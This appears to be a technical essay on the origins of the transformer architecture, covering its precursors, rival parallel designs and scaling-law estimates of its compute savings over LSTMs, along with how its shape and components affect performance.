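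The three-token example from the previous section shows that the two calculations agree. The keys were (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and the values were (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5). The outer products of the keys and values add up to a matrix with rows (25, 5) and (5, 25), and multiplying it by the query of "she", (2, 0), gives (50, 10). Attention without softmax gives 4 × (10, 0) + 0 × (0, 10) + 2 × (5, 5), which is also (50, 10).

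*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag and colleagues, 2021) sets out this equivalence in full. Schmidhuber is a co-author, but anyone can check the algebra. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits Ba and others with showing the connection in 2016, a year before the transformer was published.

Softmax is a small part of the formula, but it lets the network learn to pick out one token almost exclusively. Without it, lengthening the query only lengthens the output. For example, a query of (10, 0) gives (250, 50), the same mixture as before. With softmax, the longer query raises the weight on "Mary" from 0.768 to 0.999.

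Softmax also changes what the program has to store. The fast-weight matrix stays the same size for a text of any length, but it can hold only a limited number of associations without mixing them up. If keys have 64 entries, at most 64 of them can all be perpendicular to one another, and any further key overlaps with some of these. Schlag and colleagues identify this limit in linear attention. The exponential of a dot product cannot be written exactly as the dot product of two finite vectors, one computed from the key and the other from the query. A program that uses softmax therefore can't add everything into one matrix and has to keep every key and value, which is why a transformer's memory grows with the text.

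The 1991 network contained the core of attention, but it was recurrent, had a fixed-size memory, and lacked the softmax and multiple heads of the 2017 design. There is also little sign that it led to the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues cite 40 works, two of them co-written by Schmidhuber, and none is about fast weights, though they could have absorbed the idea indirectly. Calling the 1991 network the "first kind of Transformer" seems too strong, but there is a fair case for crediting it with attention in general.

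If Schmidhuber is right about priority, the idea existed for 26 years without transforming the field, which counts against the deep-insight view in one respect. Schmidhuber himself points out that computing power cost millions of times more in 1991. This partly matches the lore Hanson reported, in which falling hardware costs make old methods work, but the method that succeeded in 2017 was not quite the old one. Researchers have since returned to fast weights themselves, and *Fast Weight Programming and Linear Transformers* describes them as an established family of designs for language modelling.

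### Other attempts at parallel training

Several teams tried to reduce the LSTM's sequential computation at about the same time as Vaswani and his coauthors. The table gives BLEU scores for single models on the same English-German test, with a dash where there is no comparable score. Google's LSTM translator scored 24.6 on this test.

| Model | Date | Sequence mixer | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteNet | October 2016 | Convolution | 23.8 |
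| Quasi-recurrent network | November 2016 | Convolution and a simplified recurrence | – |
| ConvS2S | May 2017 | Convolution, with attention to the source sentence | 25.2 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | Attention | 28.4 |
| Simple recurrent unit | September 2017 | Simplified recurrence | – |

ByteNet, a DeepMind network, translated character by character, which is harder than working with whole words or pieces of words. *Neural Machine Translation in Linear Time* (Kalchbrenner, Espeholt and colleagues, 2016) began with a list of properties a translation network should have. Among them were parallel operations and short paths between distant tokens, two of the three measures by which Vaswani and his coauthors later compared layer types. ByteNet's convolutions combined tokens at growing distances, so a moderate number of layers could connect a whole sentence. The list also included running time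 proportional to the length of the text, which ruled out attention because attention compares every source token with every target token.

ByteNet already had much of what makes up a transformer block. Its layers had residual connections, which Kaiming He and colleagues had developed for image recognition, and layer normalization, which Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton had proposed earlier in 2016. They also included convolutions of width one, which apply the same matrix to each position separately. Vaswani and colleagues note that their feed-forward network amounts to two such convolutions. Replacing the wider convolution in a ByteNet layer with self-attention would have produced something close to a transformer block, with the operations in a different order. In their acknowledgements, Vaswani and colleagues thank Nal Kalchbrenner, who led the ByteNet work, for comments and inspiration.

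ConvS2S, from Facebook, came closer still. In *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*, Gehring, Auli and colleagues (2017) added a learned position vector to each word's vector and used residual connections throughout. Every decoder layer had dot-product attention to the source sentence. In a test model with five decoder layers, using attention in all five made training only 4% slower than using it in one, and they concluded that attention's quadratic complexity was not a bottleneck in translation. But they used attention only between the source and target sentences. Within each sentence, only convolution combined information from different words, and the decoder of their English-French model could use only the last 25 words of its own output. That model took about 37 days to train on eight GPUs. The big transformer took about a tenth as long, though its eight GPUs were probably faster.

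The remaining two designs kept recurrence and made it cheaper. Bradbury, Merity and colleagues (2016), in *Quasi-Recurrent Neural Networks*, computed the gates from the input tokens alone, without the previous hidden state, so a program could calculate them for all positions at once. The only sequential part left was

*h*ₜ = *f*ₜ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *f*ₜ) ⊙ *z*ₜ

where *f*ₜ is the forget gate and *z*ₜ the new content. This takes a few multiplications per entry and no matrix. On a small language-modelling benchmark, the network reached a perplexity of 79.9, compared with 82.0 for an LSTM of similar size. A single layer ran up to 16.9 times as fast as an LSTM layer when the batch was small and the texts long. With 256 texts in a batch, the advantage fell to 1.3 times, because large batches already kept the GPU busy.

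*Simple Recurrent Units for Highly Parallelizable Recurrence* (2017) takes a similar approach and reports training five to nine times as fast as an LSTM on sentence classification. A 2018 revision combines the units with the transformer and reports an average gain of 0.7 BLEU on English-German translation, which suggests that recurrence was still useful.

Even the short sequential part does not have to run in sequence. Two steps of the form *h*₁ = *f*₁*h*₀ + *b*₁ and *h*₂ = *f*₂*h*₁ + *b*₂ combine into

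*h*₂ = (*f*₂*f*₁)*h*₀ + (*f*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂)

which has the same form as a single step. A program can therefore combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, and finish 1,000 steps in about ten rounds. *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length* (2017) applies this method to quasi-recurrent networks and to the first version of simple recurrent units. It made them up to nine times faster again, with the same results. By September 2017, then, it was possible to train a recurrent network in parallel, provided that its memory update was linear and its gates did not depend on the memory.

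### What the 2017 team added

A note in the transformer paper records who contributed what. Jakob Uszkoreit, who had also worked on the sentence-comparison model of Parikh and colleagues, proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first transformers. Noam Shazeer proposed scaling the dot products, using several heads, and using position vectors with no trained parameters. Niki Parmar and Llion Jones tried many variants, and Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez wrote new software that greatly improved the results. Kaiser had also co-written a 2016 paper, *Can Active Memory Replace Attention?*, which explored the opposite idea of replacing attention with another mechanism.

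Later accounts agree with the note. A Financial Times article, *Transformers the Google scientists who pioneered an AI revolution*, reports that Shazeer, who was frustrated with existing ways of generating language, overheard Uszkoreit and Vaswani discussing self-attention in a hallway and decided to join them. According to the article, the scientists expected that processing a whole sentence at once would be faster and more accurate, and early English-German prototypes confirmed this. NVIDIA's account of a 2024 panel with members of the team says that they first set out to overcome the limitations of recurrent networks. People who remember a success years later may make their reasoning tidier than it was, but the contribution note was written at the time.

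"Attention Is All You Need" made a narrow claim to novelty. To the team's knowledge, the transformer was the first "transduction model" to rely entirely on self-attention, without convolution or "sequence-aligned" recurrence. Transduction means turning one sequence into another, so the claim does not cover the model by Parikh and colleagues, which produced a label. Thequalifier "sequence-aligned" allows for memory networks, which repeated their attention step but did not go through the text word by word. The table compares the transformer's main parts with earlier work.

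| Part | Earlier example | What was different in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention over stored vectors | Bahdanau and colleagues | Scores divided by √*d*ₖ |
| Dot-product scores | Parikh and colleagues | Separate matrices for queries and keys |
| Self-attention | Cheng and colleagues | Several heads in every layer, with no recurrence |
| Position vectors | Gehring and colleagues | Sines and cosines instead of learned numbers |
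| Residual connections and layer normalization | Kalchbrenner and colleagues | Placed around attention and feed-forward layers |

The choice of position vectors made little difference, but using a single attention head lowered the score by 0.9 BLEU. If the loss were the same on the main test, a base transformer with one head would have scored about 26.4, matching the best earlier system, which combined several models.

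In *Five Months in Munich*, the blogger akmaier takes the claim for 1991 seriously but credits the 2017 team with finding a combination that made attention useful for general purposes. It includes the training recipe and matrix shapes that suit the hardware. This description is reasonable, but it leaves open whether finding such a combination counts as an insight.

### Whether a recombination can be an insight

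Hanson reported the view that new architectures almost always rearrange older ones. The transformer fits this view well, since every part of it had a close precedent. Some researchers regard even the decision to combine those parts as an obvious next step. *Enhancing Neural Machine Translation of Low-Resource Languages* (2024) describes testing whether attention could do most of the translation by itself as "a natural line of investigation" once attention existed, though this judgment came seven years after the transformer, when the answer was already known.

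An idea can still be a deep insight if its parts are old. Yudkowsky's model case, the Bayes net, combined probability theory with diagrams of arrows, both of which were old when Pearl put them together. It is fairer to ask whether well-informed people had overlooked the combination or doubted that it would work.

*Transformadores* (2023), a Spanish-language review, calls the removal of recurrence the most important milestone for networks that use attention. The work of rival teams suggests that this step was not obvious. Kalchbrenner and colleagues wanted parallel training and short paths, but they avoided attention because of the computation it required. Gehring and colleagues measured that computation and found it small, but still used convolution within each sentence. Bradbury and colleagues kept a recurrence, though their translation model also used attention to the source. All three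 teams had the same goal and knew about attention, but none made it the only way to move information between positions.

One reason not to make too much of this is that the step from the 2016 sentence-comparison model was short, and Uszkoreit worked on both models. Parikh and colleagues had shown that attention and feed-forward layers could match an LSTM on one task. They concluded only that comparing pairs of words mattered more for this task than representing whole sentences. Generating text was a much harder test, because word order matters more and the model has to build on its own output. Still, the new idea was largely that a method that worked on an easy problem would also work on a hard one with enough layers.

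Recurrence also did not have to be removed. The LSTM was slow because of the matrix product with the previous hidden state, and simplified recurrent designs removed this product while keeping a running memory. Recurrence did not harm quality either. Chen and colleagues matched the transformer's translations with an improved LSTM in 2018, and simple recurrent units improved the transformer itself. The discovery was therefore that a model could do without recurrence, not that recurrence had been holding models back. In 2017 nobody had trained the simplified designs at a scale that would show whether they could have taken the transformer's place.

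The team did have reasons to expect the design to work, which matters if an insight includes knowing why a method succeeds. But their arguments about sequential steps and path lengths gave no reason to expect that it would also work for images, computer code and conversation, as it later did. They planned to try it on images, audio and video, but their paper gives no argument that it would succeed there.

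The transformer passes the fairer version of the novelty test, but not by a wide margin. Its central idea was compact enough for one person to propose and another to pick up from a hallway conversation. Turning it into a model that beat every rival required scaling the dot products, using multiple attention heads, testing many variants and building new software tools. Hanson would have counted most of that work as content.

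## How much training compute the transformer saves over the LSTM

Most of the transformer's parts were old, but combining them could still have had a large effect. Estimates of its compute-equivalent gain over earlier designs range from about 7-fold to several hundredfold, partly because researchers compared different models and worked at different scales. The most careful experiment so far suggests that the saving grows with the amount of compute, so no single number is correct.

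### A fixed saving and a growing one

Researchers estimate the irreducible loss, which would remain at any scale, and subtract it from the total loss. They then fit a power law to the remainder, called the reducible loss. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent.

Suppose an LSTM trained with *C* operations has a reducible loss of *A* × *C*^(−α), and a transformer has *B* × *C*^(−β). Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the compute-equivalent gain as a function *f*(*C*) rather than a single number. A transformer trained with *C*/*f*(*C*) operations matches an LSTM trained with *C*. Setting the two losses equal gives

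*B* × (*C*/*f*)^(−β) = *A* × *C*^(−α)

and solving for *f* gives

*f*(*C*) = (*A*/*B*)^(1/β) × *C*^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, the power of *C* is zero and the two lines on the graph are parallel. If the transformer's exponent is larger, the lines spread apart. With α/β = 0.8, for example, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.2, or about 1.6.

### An experiment with small language models

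Gundlach and his coauthors trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. They trained every model on C4, a large collection of web text, in sequences of 128 tokens, using about 40 tokens per parameter. The transformers had the usual recent refinements. The LSTMs followed a strong recipe that Melis, Dyer and Blunsom published in 2017.

To treat the LSTM fairly, the team tried eight learning rates (the size of the adjustments made in training) at eleven model widths for each design, and fitted a rule for the best rate at each size. They also left out dropout, which was part of the 2017 recipe, after finding that it raised the loss of a small LSTM from 5.9 to 6.5.

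They set the irreducible loss at 1.9 and fitted a line to each design's best results from 10¹⁶ operations upward. The transformer's reducible loss was 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093) and the LSTM's was 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067). To reach a reducible loss of 3.4, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and to reach 2.5 it needed 29 times less. The gap grows because the transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases. Going from 3.4 to 2.5 takes about 27 times more compute for a transformer and about 98 times more for an LSTM.

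Adding back the 1.9 gives total losses of 5.3 and 4.4, or perplexities of about 200 and 81, neither of which is impressive by current standards.

With these coefficients, the formula becomes *f*(*C*) = 0.00024 × *C*^0.28. The table shows its values at four compute budgets. The last column uses the team's separate fit for an older-style transformer, in which they undid four later changes.

| Compute spent on the LSTM | Gain of a modern transformer | Gain of an older-style transformer |
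|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7 | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 26 | 22 |
| 10²⁰ | 93 | 70 |
| 10²² | 340 | 220 |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM by about 1.9 and the older transformer's by about 1.8. So even at the largest budget, most of the advantage does not depend on improvements made after 2017.

The formula starts from the LSTM's training compute, and the saving is different if we start from the transformer's. A transformer could match an LSTM trained with 10²² operations while using 340 times less compute. But an LSTM would need about 3,200 times more compute to match a transformer trained with 10²² operations, because it would have to continue much further along its flatter line. Both numbers follow from the same two fits, so a gain quoted "at 10²²" is ambiguous unless we specify which model used that much compute.

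The group estimates that the transformer saves a factor of 77 at the compute levels of 2017 and 352 at those of 2023, when they put a typical notable model at 1.3 × 10²² operations. The 352 is close to the table's 340 mostly by coincidence, because it compares the LSTM with an older-style transformer whose developers divided their budget badly between parameters and data. The group assumes these developers followed the advice in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which put too little of a growing budget into data. Correcting the split multiplies the saving by 3.7, to about 1,300. The fitted lines give a similar factor, 1,400, if the transformer's budget is 1.3 × 10²² operations.

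Later refinements bring the total gain since the LSTM to 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their shares using logarithms: ln 352 / ln 3,360 = 0.72. By this measure, replacing the LSTM accounts for 72% of the efficiency gain they could reconstruct, though this share depends heavily on the extrapolation to 2023.

### How far the lines can be trusted

At six operations per parameter per token, the largest LSTM in the experiment took about 10¹⁷ operations to train. The 2023 budget is about 130,000 times larger. Even the 29-fold gain may depend on extrapolating the LSTM's fitted line a short way past the data, since by that fit an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations to reach that loss.

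Small errors in slope become large over such distances. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the difference between the exponents 25% smaller or larger while holding the LSTM's loss at 10¹⁶ operations to its measured value. The total gain of 3,360 then became 485 or 35,860. When they instead kept the coefficient *A* fixed, the range was 17 to 2.16 million, but this test is less informative because it also changes the losses inside the measured range. Under the first method, the 340 in the table above ranges from 130 to 890.

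The statistical error is much smaller than 25%, since Gundlach and colleagues give the LSTM's exponent as 0.067 ± 0.001. The bigger concern is that the LSTMs could have been trained better, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have made no similar effort for LSTMs. The transformer's exponent agrees with the 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and others found in a separate study. Gundlach's team could not check the LSTM's exponent this way because they found very little research on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that a more thorough search for good training settings might narrow the gap or even change the slope.

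The shape of the LSTMs is another reason for doubt. Each had a single recurrent layer and grew only in width, while the transformers also grew in depth. At the largest width, 384, the table of token vectors held 50,257 × 384 = 19.3 million of the LSTM's 20.5 million parameters. The recurrent layer, which the comparison was meant to test, held only about 6%. In the largest transformer, the attention and feed-forward layers held more than half of the parameters.

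In a much wider LSTM, the recurrent layer would hold a larger share of the parameters, because its size grows with the square of the width and the table's does not. The loss might then follow a different line, though not obviously a better one. The team also trained two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every scale and had a flatter slope.

Two other choices probably bias the comparison in opposite directions. The training program sent error signals back through at most 32 steps of the LSTM, so the LSTM got no direct training in keeping information for longer than that. This favours the transformer, which could learn from connections across all 128 tokens. But 128 tokens is roughly a paragraph, and a transformer's ability to look far back helps little in a text that short.

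The speed tests by Pöppel and colleagues, described earlier, allow a rough check at a larger scale, since each model took about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. If the irreducible loss was again 1.9, their reported perplexities correspond to reducible losses of 0.99 for the transformer and 1.19 to 1.35 for the LSTMs. An exponent of 0.093 then implies that a transformer could have matched the LSTMs with 7 to 30 times less compute.

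The formula gives 55 at that budget. The check is crude because its irreducible loss and exponent come from models trained on other text. Those LSTMs also replaced only the attention in a transformer, and the parts that remained may have helped them. Still, the check suggests that a gain in the tens at 10¹⁹ operations is about right, and that the formula may somewhat overstate the transformer's advantage.

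### Evidence on the slope from other experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Amazon researchers Droppo and Elibol (2021) had already found different slopes for LSTMs and transformers in speech. They trained both to predict the next moments of a recording, using up to 23,000 hours of voice commands. Their LSTMs were better equipped than those of Gundlach and colleagues, with several layers, layer normalization and residual connections. The exponents were 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer. To halve its reducible loss, an LSTM needed 63.5 times as much compute and a transformer 33.7 times as much.

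At small sizes the LSTM was ahead, so a researcher who tested only small models would have chosen it. The two slopes imply that the gain grows about 1.4 times for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 1.9 times for text. Starting from equality, a transformer would need about thirteen tenfold increases to reach a hundredfold gain, compared with about seven for text. The speech result therefore supports a growing advantage, but one that grows more slowly. This may mean that a better-built LSTM falls behind more slowly, but it could equally reflect a difference between speech and text.

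Other work found that architecture hardly affects the slope. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained LSTMs and recurrent highway networks on growing amounts of text. The two had nearly the same exponent, about 0.066, even though their internal structure differs considerably. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a 2022 study of translation by Bansal and others as evidence that exponents change little between architectures.

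The conflict is smaller than it looks. Hestness and colleagues compared two recurrent networks, and their exponent describes how loss falls with more data, not with more compute. A common form of the scaling law has separate terms for model size and data:

*L* = *E* + *P*/*N*^*p* + *Q*/*D*^*q*

Here *E* is the irreducible loss, *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. If developers divide their compute optimally between parameters and data, the reducible loss falls as a power of compute, with exponent *pq*/(*p* + *q*). Well-known estimates for transformers are *p* = 0.34 and *q* = 0.28, which give an exponent of 0.154. If another design had the same data exponent *q* but made worse use of extra parameters, so that *p* was only 0.17, its compute exponent would be 0.106.

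Some evidence suggests that LSTMs make worse use of extra parameters than transformers, at least in longer texts. Kaplan and colleagues trained both designs on the same web text in passages of 1,024 tokens and compared models with equal numbers of parameters, not counting embeddings. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but they were worse at predicting later tokens.

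This result suggests that much of the advantage comes from the transformer's direct access to earlier tokens, which helps little at the start of a passage. The comparison doesn't measure the compute-equivalent gain, because it held parameters equal rather than compute. But it implies that the measured gain should depend on the length of the text, and that tests on 128 tokens may understate it.

### Estimates from published scores

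Another approach is to collect published results. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) gathered the test scores of about 230 language models, 103 of them transformers and most of the rest recurrent networks. They fitted a scaling law of the kind above, with terms for general progress over time, and allowed the loss of transformers to differ from that of other models by one constant factor. In the best fit, transformers had a 5.4% lower loss.

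Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM at 9.6 for 10²⁵ operations, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3 to 34.5, and at 8.4 for 10²² operations. They had given 7.2 in an earlier version of the paper, so the estimate is sensitive to details of the analysis.

A gain of 8.4 is far below the hundreds that Gundlach and colleagues calculate for a similar budget. Much of the difference comes from the assumptions. Ho and colleagues gave all architectures the same exponents in their main model, so the gain could barely change with scale. Some alternatives they tried, which let the exponents vary, fitted the data almost as well, so the data don't show whether the gain grows with scale. The gain also depends on the comparison group, which mixes LSTMs with simpler recurrent networks and newer designs.

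The size of the gain is also fragile because it depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.05, a 5.4% cut in loss is equivalent to about 3 times the compute. A gain of 9.6 times requires an exponent of only about 0.025. A small exponent is expected here, because the main model left out the irreducible loss and so treats some loss that can't be removed as reducible. It is also difficult to separate the effect of the design from the effect of scale, because people who had a lot of compute after 2018 mostly used it on transformers.

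Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that a transformer matched a 2014 model at English-French translation with 61 times less compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite this result as a 60-fold saving for the transition from LSTM to transformer, but mistakenly attribute it to Ho and colleagues. The 2014 model had no attention, so the comparison covers three years of progress, and attributing the whole saving to the transformer overstates its contribution.

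Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that the transformer needs 20 to 50 times less training compute than the LSTM. They trained no LSTMs for this estimate, but derived it from the translation results in Vaswani et al. (2017). For the lower end, they divided 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations by the base transformer's 3.3 × 10¹⁸, which gives 23. For the upper end, they divided 1.2 × 10²¹ by the big transformer's 2.3 × 10¹⁹, which gives 52. They describe 7.7 × 10¹⁹ as the training compute of an English-French system, but the transformer paper lists it for an English-German one.

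The more serious problem is that both of the high-compute systems were ensembles of convolutional networks, not LSTMs. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained models, which takes much more compute for a small gain in accuracy. A single convolutional network of the same kind used 9.6 × 10¹⁸ operations on English-German and scored 25.2 BLEU, while the ensemble used eight times as many and scored 26.4. Compared with the single network, the base transformer's saving falls from 23 times to about 3 times, though it also scored 2.1 points higher.

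The 2017 results support almost any estimate of the saving, depending on which systems are compared. On English-German, the big transformer used the same amount of compute as the single-model version of Google's LSTM translator, but scored 3.8 points higher. On English-French, the base transformer used over 300 times less compute than the convolutional ensemble, but scored 3.2 points lower. A fair estimate requires systems with equal scores, which are rare in the tables. For the LSTM, the most useful comparison is probably the base transformer against Google's single model on English-German. The transformer scored 2.7 points higher with a seventh of the compute, so it reduced the compute needed to match that particular LSTM by a factor of at least 7.

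Chen and colleagues, however, built a better LSTM that matched the big transformer on English-French. Multiplying the number of GPUs by their speed and by the arithmetic per sentence gives totals for the two models within about 10% of each other. The transformer therefore needed about as many operations as the best LSTM translator, but about half the GPU time.

Differences between the LSTMs can explain why that result doesn't match a gain of 77. The LSTM translator had attention and handled only short sentences, while the LSTM language models of Gundlach and colleagues had no attention. Their experiment therefore measures the combined effect of adding attention, which dates from 2014 or earlier, and removing recurrence. To isolate what the 2017 team added, a study would have to scale up a transformer alongside an LSTM with attention over its own past states, like the one Cheng and colleagues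 built in 2016. None of these studies did so. I guess that attention accounts for most of the gain, given how well LSTMs did once they had it.

### What "less efficient" means when the gap grows

If both fitted lines continue indefinitely, an LSTM can reach any loss that a transformer can, but it needs more compute. Tenfold more compute lowers an LSTM's reducible loss by about 14% and a transformer's by about 19%. A field that had only LSTMs would have kept improving as compute grew, at a little over 70% of the pace it would have had with transformers.

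Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1 times a year. Matching a transformer trained with 10¹⁹ operations would take an LSTM about 220 times more compute, or nearly four years of growth at that rate. Matching one trained with 10²² operations would take about six years. The delay grows because the LSTM's disadvantage grows with scale. A constant tenfold disadvantage would keep a field using LSTMs about 20 months behind at any scale.

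Even this may overestimate the LSTM. Companies spent more on training because larger models were visibly better, and slower improvement would have given them less reason to continue. They might instead have spent the money looking for a better design. The two fitted lines cannot show which would have happened.

If the LSTM's loss levelled off above the transformer's, no amount of compute would let it match the transformer's lowest losses, and the compute saving would be infinite. The available fits show no sign of this. Droppo and Elibol found the same irreducible loss for both designs in speech, and Gundlach and colleagues obtained values near 1.9 for all their models. But the LSTMs in the second study were still more than two points above that level, much too far to reveal a slightly higher irreducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues' result on later tokens gives at least some reason to look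 for such a difference in long texts.

All of these gains are measured in operations, not hours or dollars. The transformer also uses GPUs better, a separate advantage of roughly 1.5 to 2 times in the comparisons by Pöppel, Chen and their colleagues. The savings in operations count against the view that the transformer succeeded mainly by letting developers use more hardware, since faster training cannot explain why it learned more from the same number of operations.

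Hanson imagined deep insights that each made a system twice as effective. Compared with an LSTM without attention, the transformer's gain equals nearly three such doublings at 10¹⁶ operations and, if the trend lines hold, more than eight at 10²². That is a large effect by Hanson's measure. But a small team with only 10¹⁶ operations would have seen fewer than three doublings, and would have needed far more compute to discover the rest, let alone use them.

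## What changing the transformer's shape and components does

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to conflict with a common summary of scaling research, which is that architecture hardly matters and only size, data and compute do. That summary combines two claims. The first is that a transformer of a given size performs about equally well whether it is deep or wide, and whether it has many attention heads or few. The second is that transformers, recurrent networks and other designs perform about equally well at the same size. Experiments that vary only the depth and width of transformers are not evidence for the second claim.

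The paper people usually cite for the summary supports only the claim about shape. Kaplan and colleagues found that width and depth had "minimal effects within a wide range", but also that LSTMs with as many parameters as a transformer were worse at predicting tokens later in the context.

### Depth and width at a fixed size

Kaplan and his coauthors compared shapes while keeping the number of parameters roughly constant. In a standard block of width *W*, attention uses four matrices of *W* × *W* entries (for queries, keys, values and the output), and the feed-forward network uses two of *W* × 4*W*. That makes 12*W*² parameters per block, so a model with *L* layers has about

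*N* = 12 × *L* × *W*²

A model with four times as many layers must therefore be half as wide. The formula leaves out the table of token vectors. When the team included it, loss seemed to depend strongly on the number of layers, probably because the table holds most of the parameters in small, shallow models.

Their most striking comparison was between a model with 48 layers of width 1,600, the shape of OpenAI's GPT-2, and one with only 6 layers of width 4,288:

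12 × 48 × 1,600² = 1.47 billion

12 × 6 × 4,288² = 1.32 billion

The second model had an eighth of the layers and 10% fewer parameters, yet its loss was within 3% of the first model's. The ratio of width to depth was 33 in the first and 715 in the second. Across the experiment, this ratio could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on loss, and the number of heads and the width of the feed-forward network mattered about as little. Only models with fewer than two layers or extreme width-to-depth ratios departed clearly from the trend.

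With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues measured, though, making up 3% takes about 1.8 times as much compute (1.03^(1/0.05)). That would matter a lot to a company paying for a large training run. The difference is still small next to the transformer's gain over the LSTM, and it comes from a shape few developers would choose.

### Why later studies disagree about depth

Two models with the same loss can differ in how useful they are. For *Scale Efficiently* (2021), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google trained more than 200 transformers with 5 million to 30 billion parameters, then trained them further on language-understanding tasks. Shape hardly affected the loss in the original training, as Kaplan and colleagues had found, but it mattered a good deal on the tasks. A model with 12 very large layers had a lower perplexity than one with 32 smaller layers but did worse on the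 tasks, scoring 76.5 against 79.9 on one benchmark. The deep, narrow models that Tay and colleagues recommend matched a standard model's task performance with half the parameters and trained 40% faster. The number of heads still made little difference.

In *Gemstones* (2025), McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained 22 transformers with 50 million to 2 billion parameters and 3 to 80 layers. For the same number of operations, deeper models had lower loss and answered more benchmark questions correctly. When compared by GPU hours instead, wider models did better, because the team's software could split wide layers across many chips more easily. They note that other software might change this result.

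*Scaling Laws of Decoder-Only Models on the Multilingual Machine Translation Task* (2024) reports that extra depth and extra width reduced loss equally for the same number of operations, but the wider models translated faster. A computer has to run layers one after another, like the steps of an LSTM, while a wider layer only makes the matrix products larger. The choice of shape may therefore depend more on the hardware than on how well the model learns.

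Some researchers have found a large penalty for depth. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, tested 30 shapes with up to 7 billion parameters and concluded that beyond a certain depth, more layers make a model worse. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, had already offered an explanation for such results. Residual connections make every block add to the same running vector, so a deeper model makes more additions, and training settings that suit a shallow model are wrong for a deep one. Their method, CompleteP, scales down each block's contribution in proportion to the number of layers and adjusts the learning rates and other settings to match. The table compares the best shape in each test with a much deeper model of similar size.

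| Test | Best shape (layers × width) | Deeper shape | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fahim and Karim, 1 billion parameters | 24 × 1,792 | 80 × 1,024 | 5.6% |
| Fahim and Karim, 7 billion | 32 × 4,096 | 64 × 2,816 | 5.2% |
| Dey and colleagues, 1.5 billion, older settings | 32 × 1,984 | 179 × 832 | 3.6% |
| Dey and colleagues, 1.5 billion, CompleteP | 32 × 1,984 | 179 × 832 | 1.9% |

With CompleteP, a 179-layer model lost only 1.9%, and models with a width-to-depth ratio as low as 12 stayed within 1% of the best loss. The 80-layer model that did badly in Fahim and Karim's test had a ratio of 13. Fahim and Karim used the same peak learning rate for every shape and trained each shape once, so much of the penalty they measured probably comes from the training settings.

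Their proposed depth limit, about 2.43 × ln *W* for a model of width *W*, also fits their own results poorly. For a width of 2,432 it gives 19 layers, but their best model with 3 billion parameters had that width and 40 layers. The limit would also make GPT-3, with 96 layers, about four times too deep.

Dey and colleagues argue that the learning-rate rule in *Gemstones* held deep models back too. If so, *Gemstones* understated the advantage of depth.

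Shape seems to matter even less than Kaplan and colleagues thought, if developers know how to train each shape. Finding that out took about five years and a lot of theory. Deep transformers looked worse than they were because researchers trained them with settings that suited shallower ones. Any design that has been studied less than the transformer, including the LSTM, could be underrated for the same reason.

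### Replacing one component at a time

Since 2017, researchers have proposed replacements for nearly every part of the transformer block. Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect of several of them. They started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, undid one change at a time, and recorded how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Modern choice | Alternative | Compute-equivalent gain |
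|---|---|---|
| Normalizing before each part of a block | Normalizing after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sines and cosines | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU feed-forward layer | GELU feed-forward layer | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Inverse square-root schedule | under 1.05 |

An optimizer is the rule that turns error signals into parameter changes. Rotary encoding rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. SwiGLU and GELU are non-linear steps in the feed-forward network, and RMSNorm is a simpler normalization that does not subtract the mean.

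Each of these choices saved less than a factor of two. The second-largest gain is not an improvement on the 2017 design, because Vaswani and his coauthors already used Adam, which did about as well as AdamW in this test.

Gundlach and his coauthors built an early-style transformer by reverting the normalization, position encoding, feed-forward layer and learning-rate schedule together. The modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient, although multiplying the separate gains predicts 3.55 times. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because the other parts do not suit it. Multiplying separately measured gains therefore tends to overestimate progress.

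The later changes also barely affected the slope. The early-style transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093 and well above the LSTM's 0.067. The modern transformer's gain over the early one therefore grows by only about 10% for each tenfold increase in compute. Starting from 1.33, the gain would reach about 2.4 after a millionfold increase.

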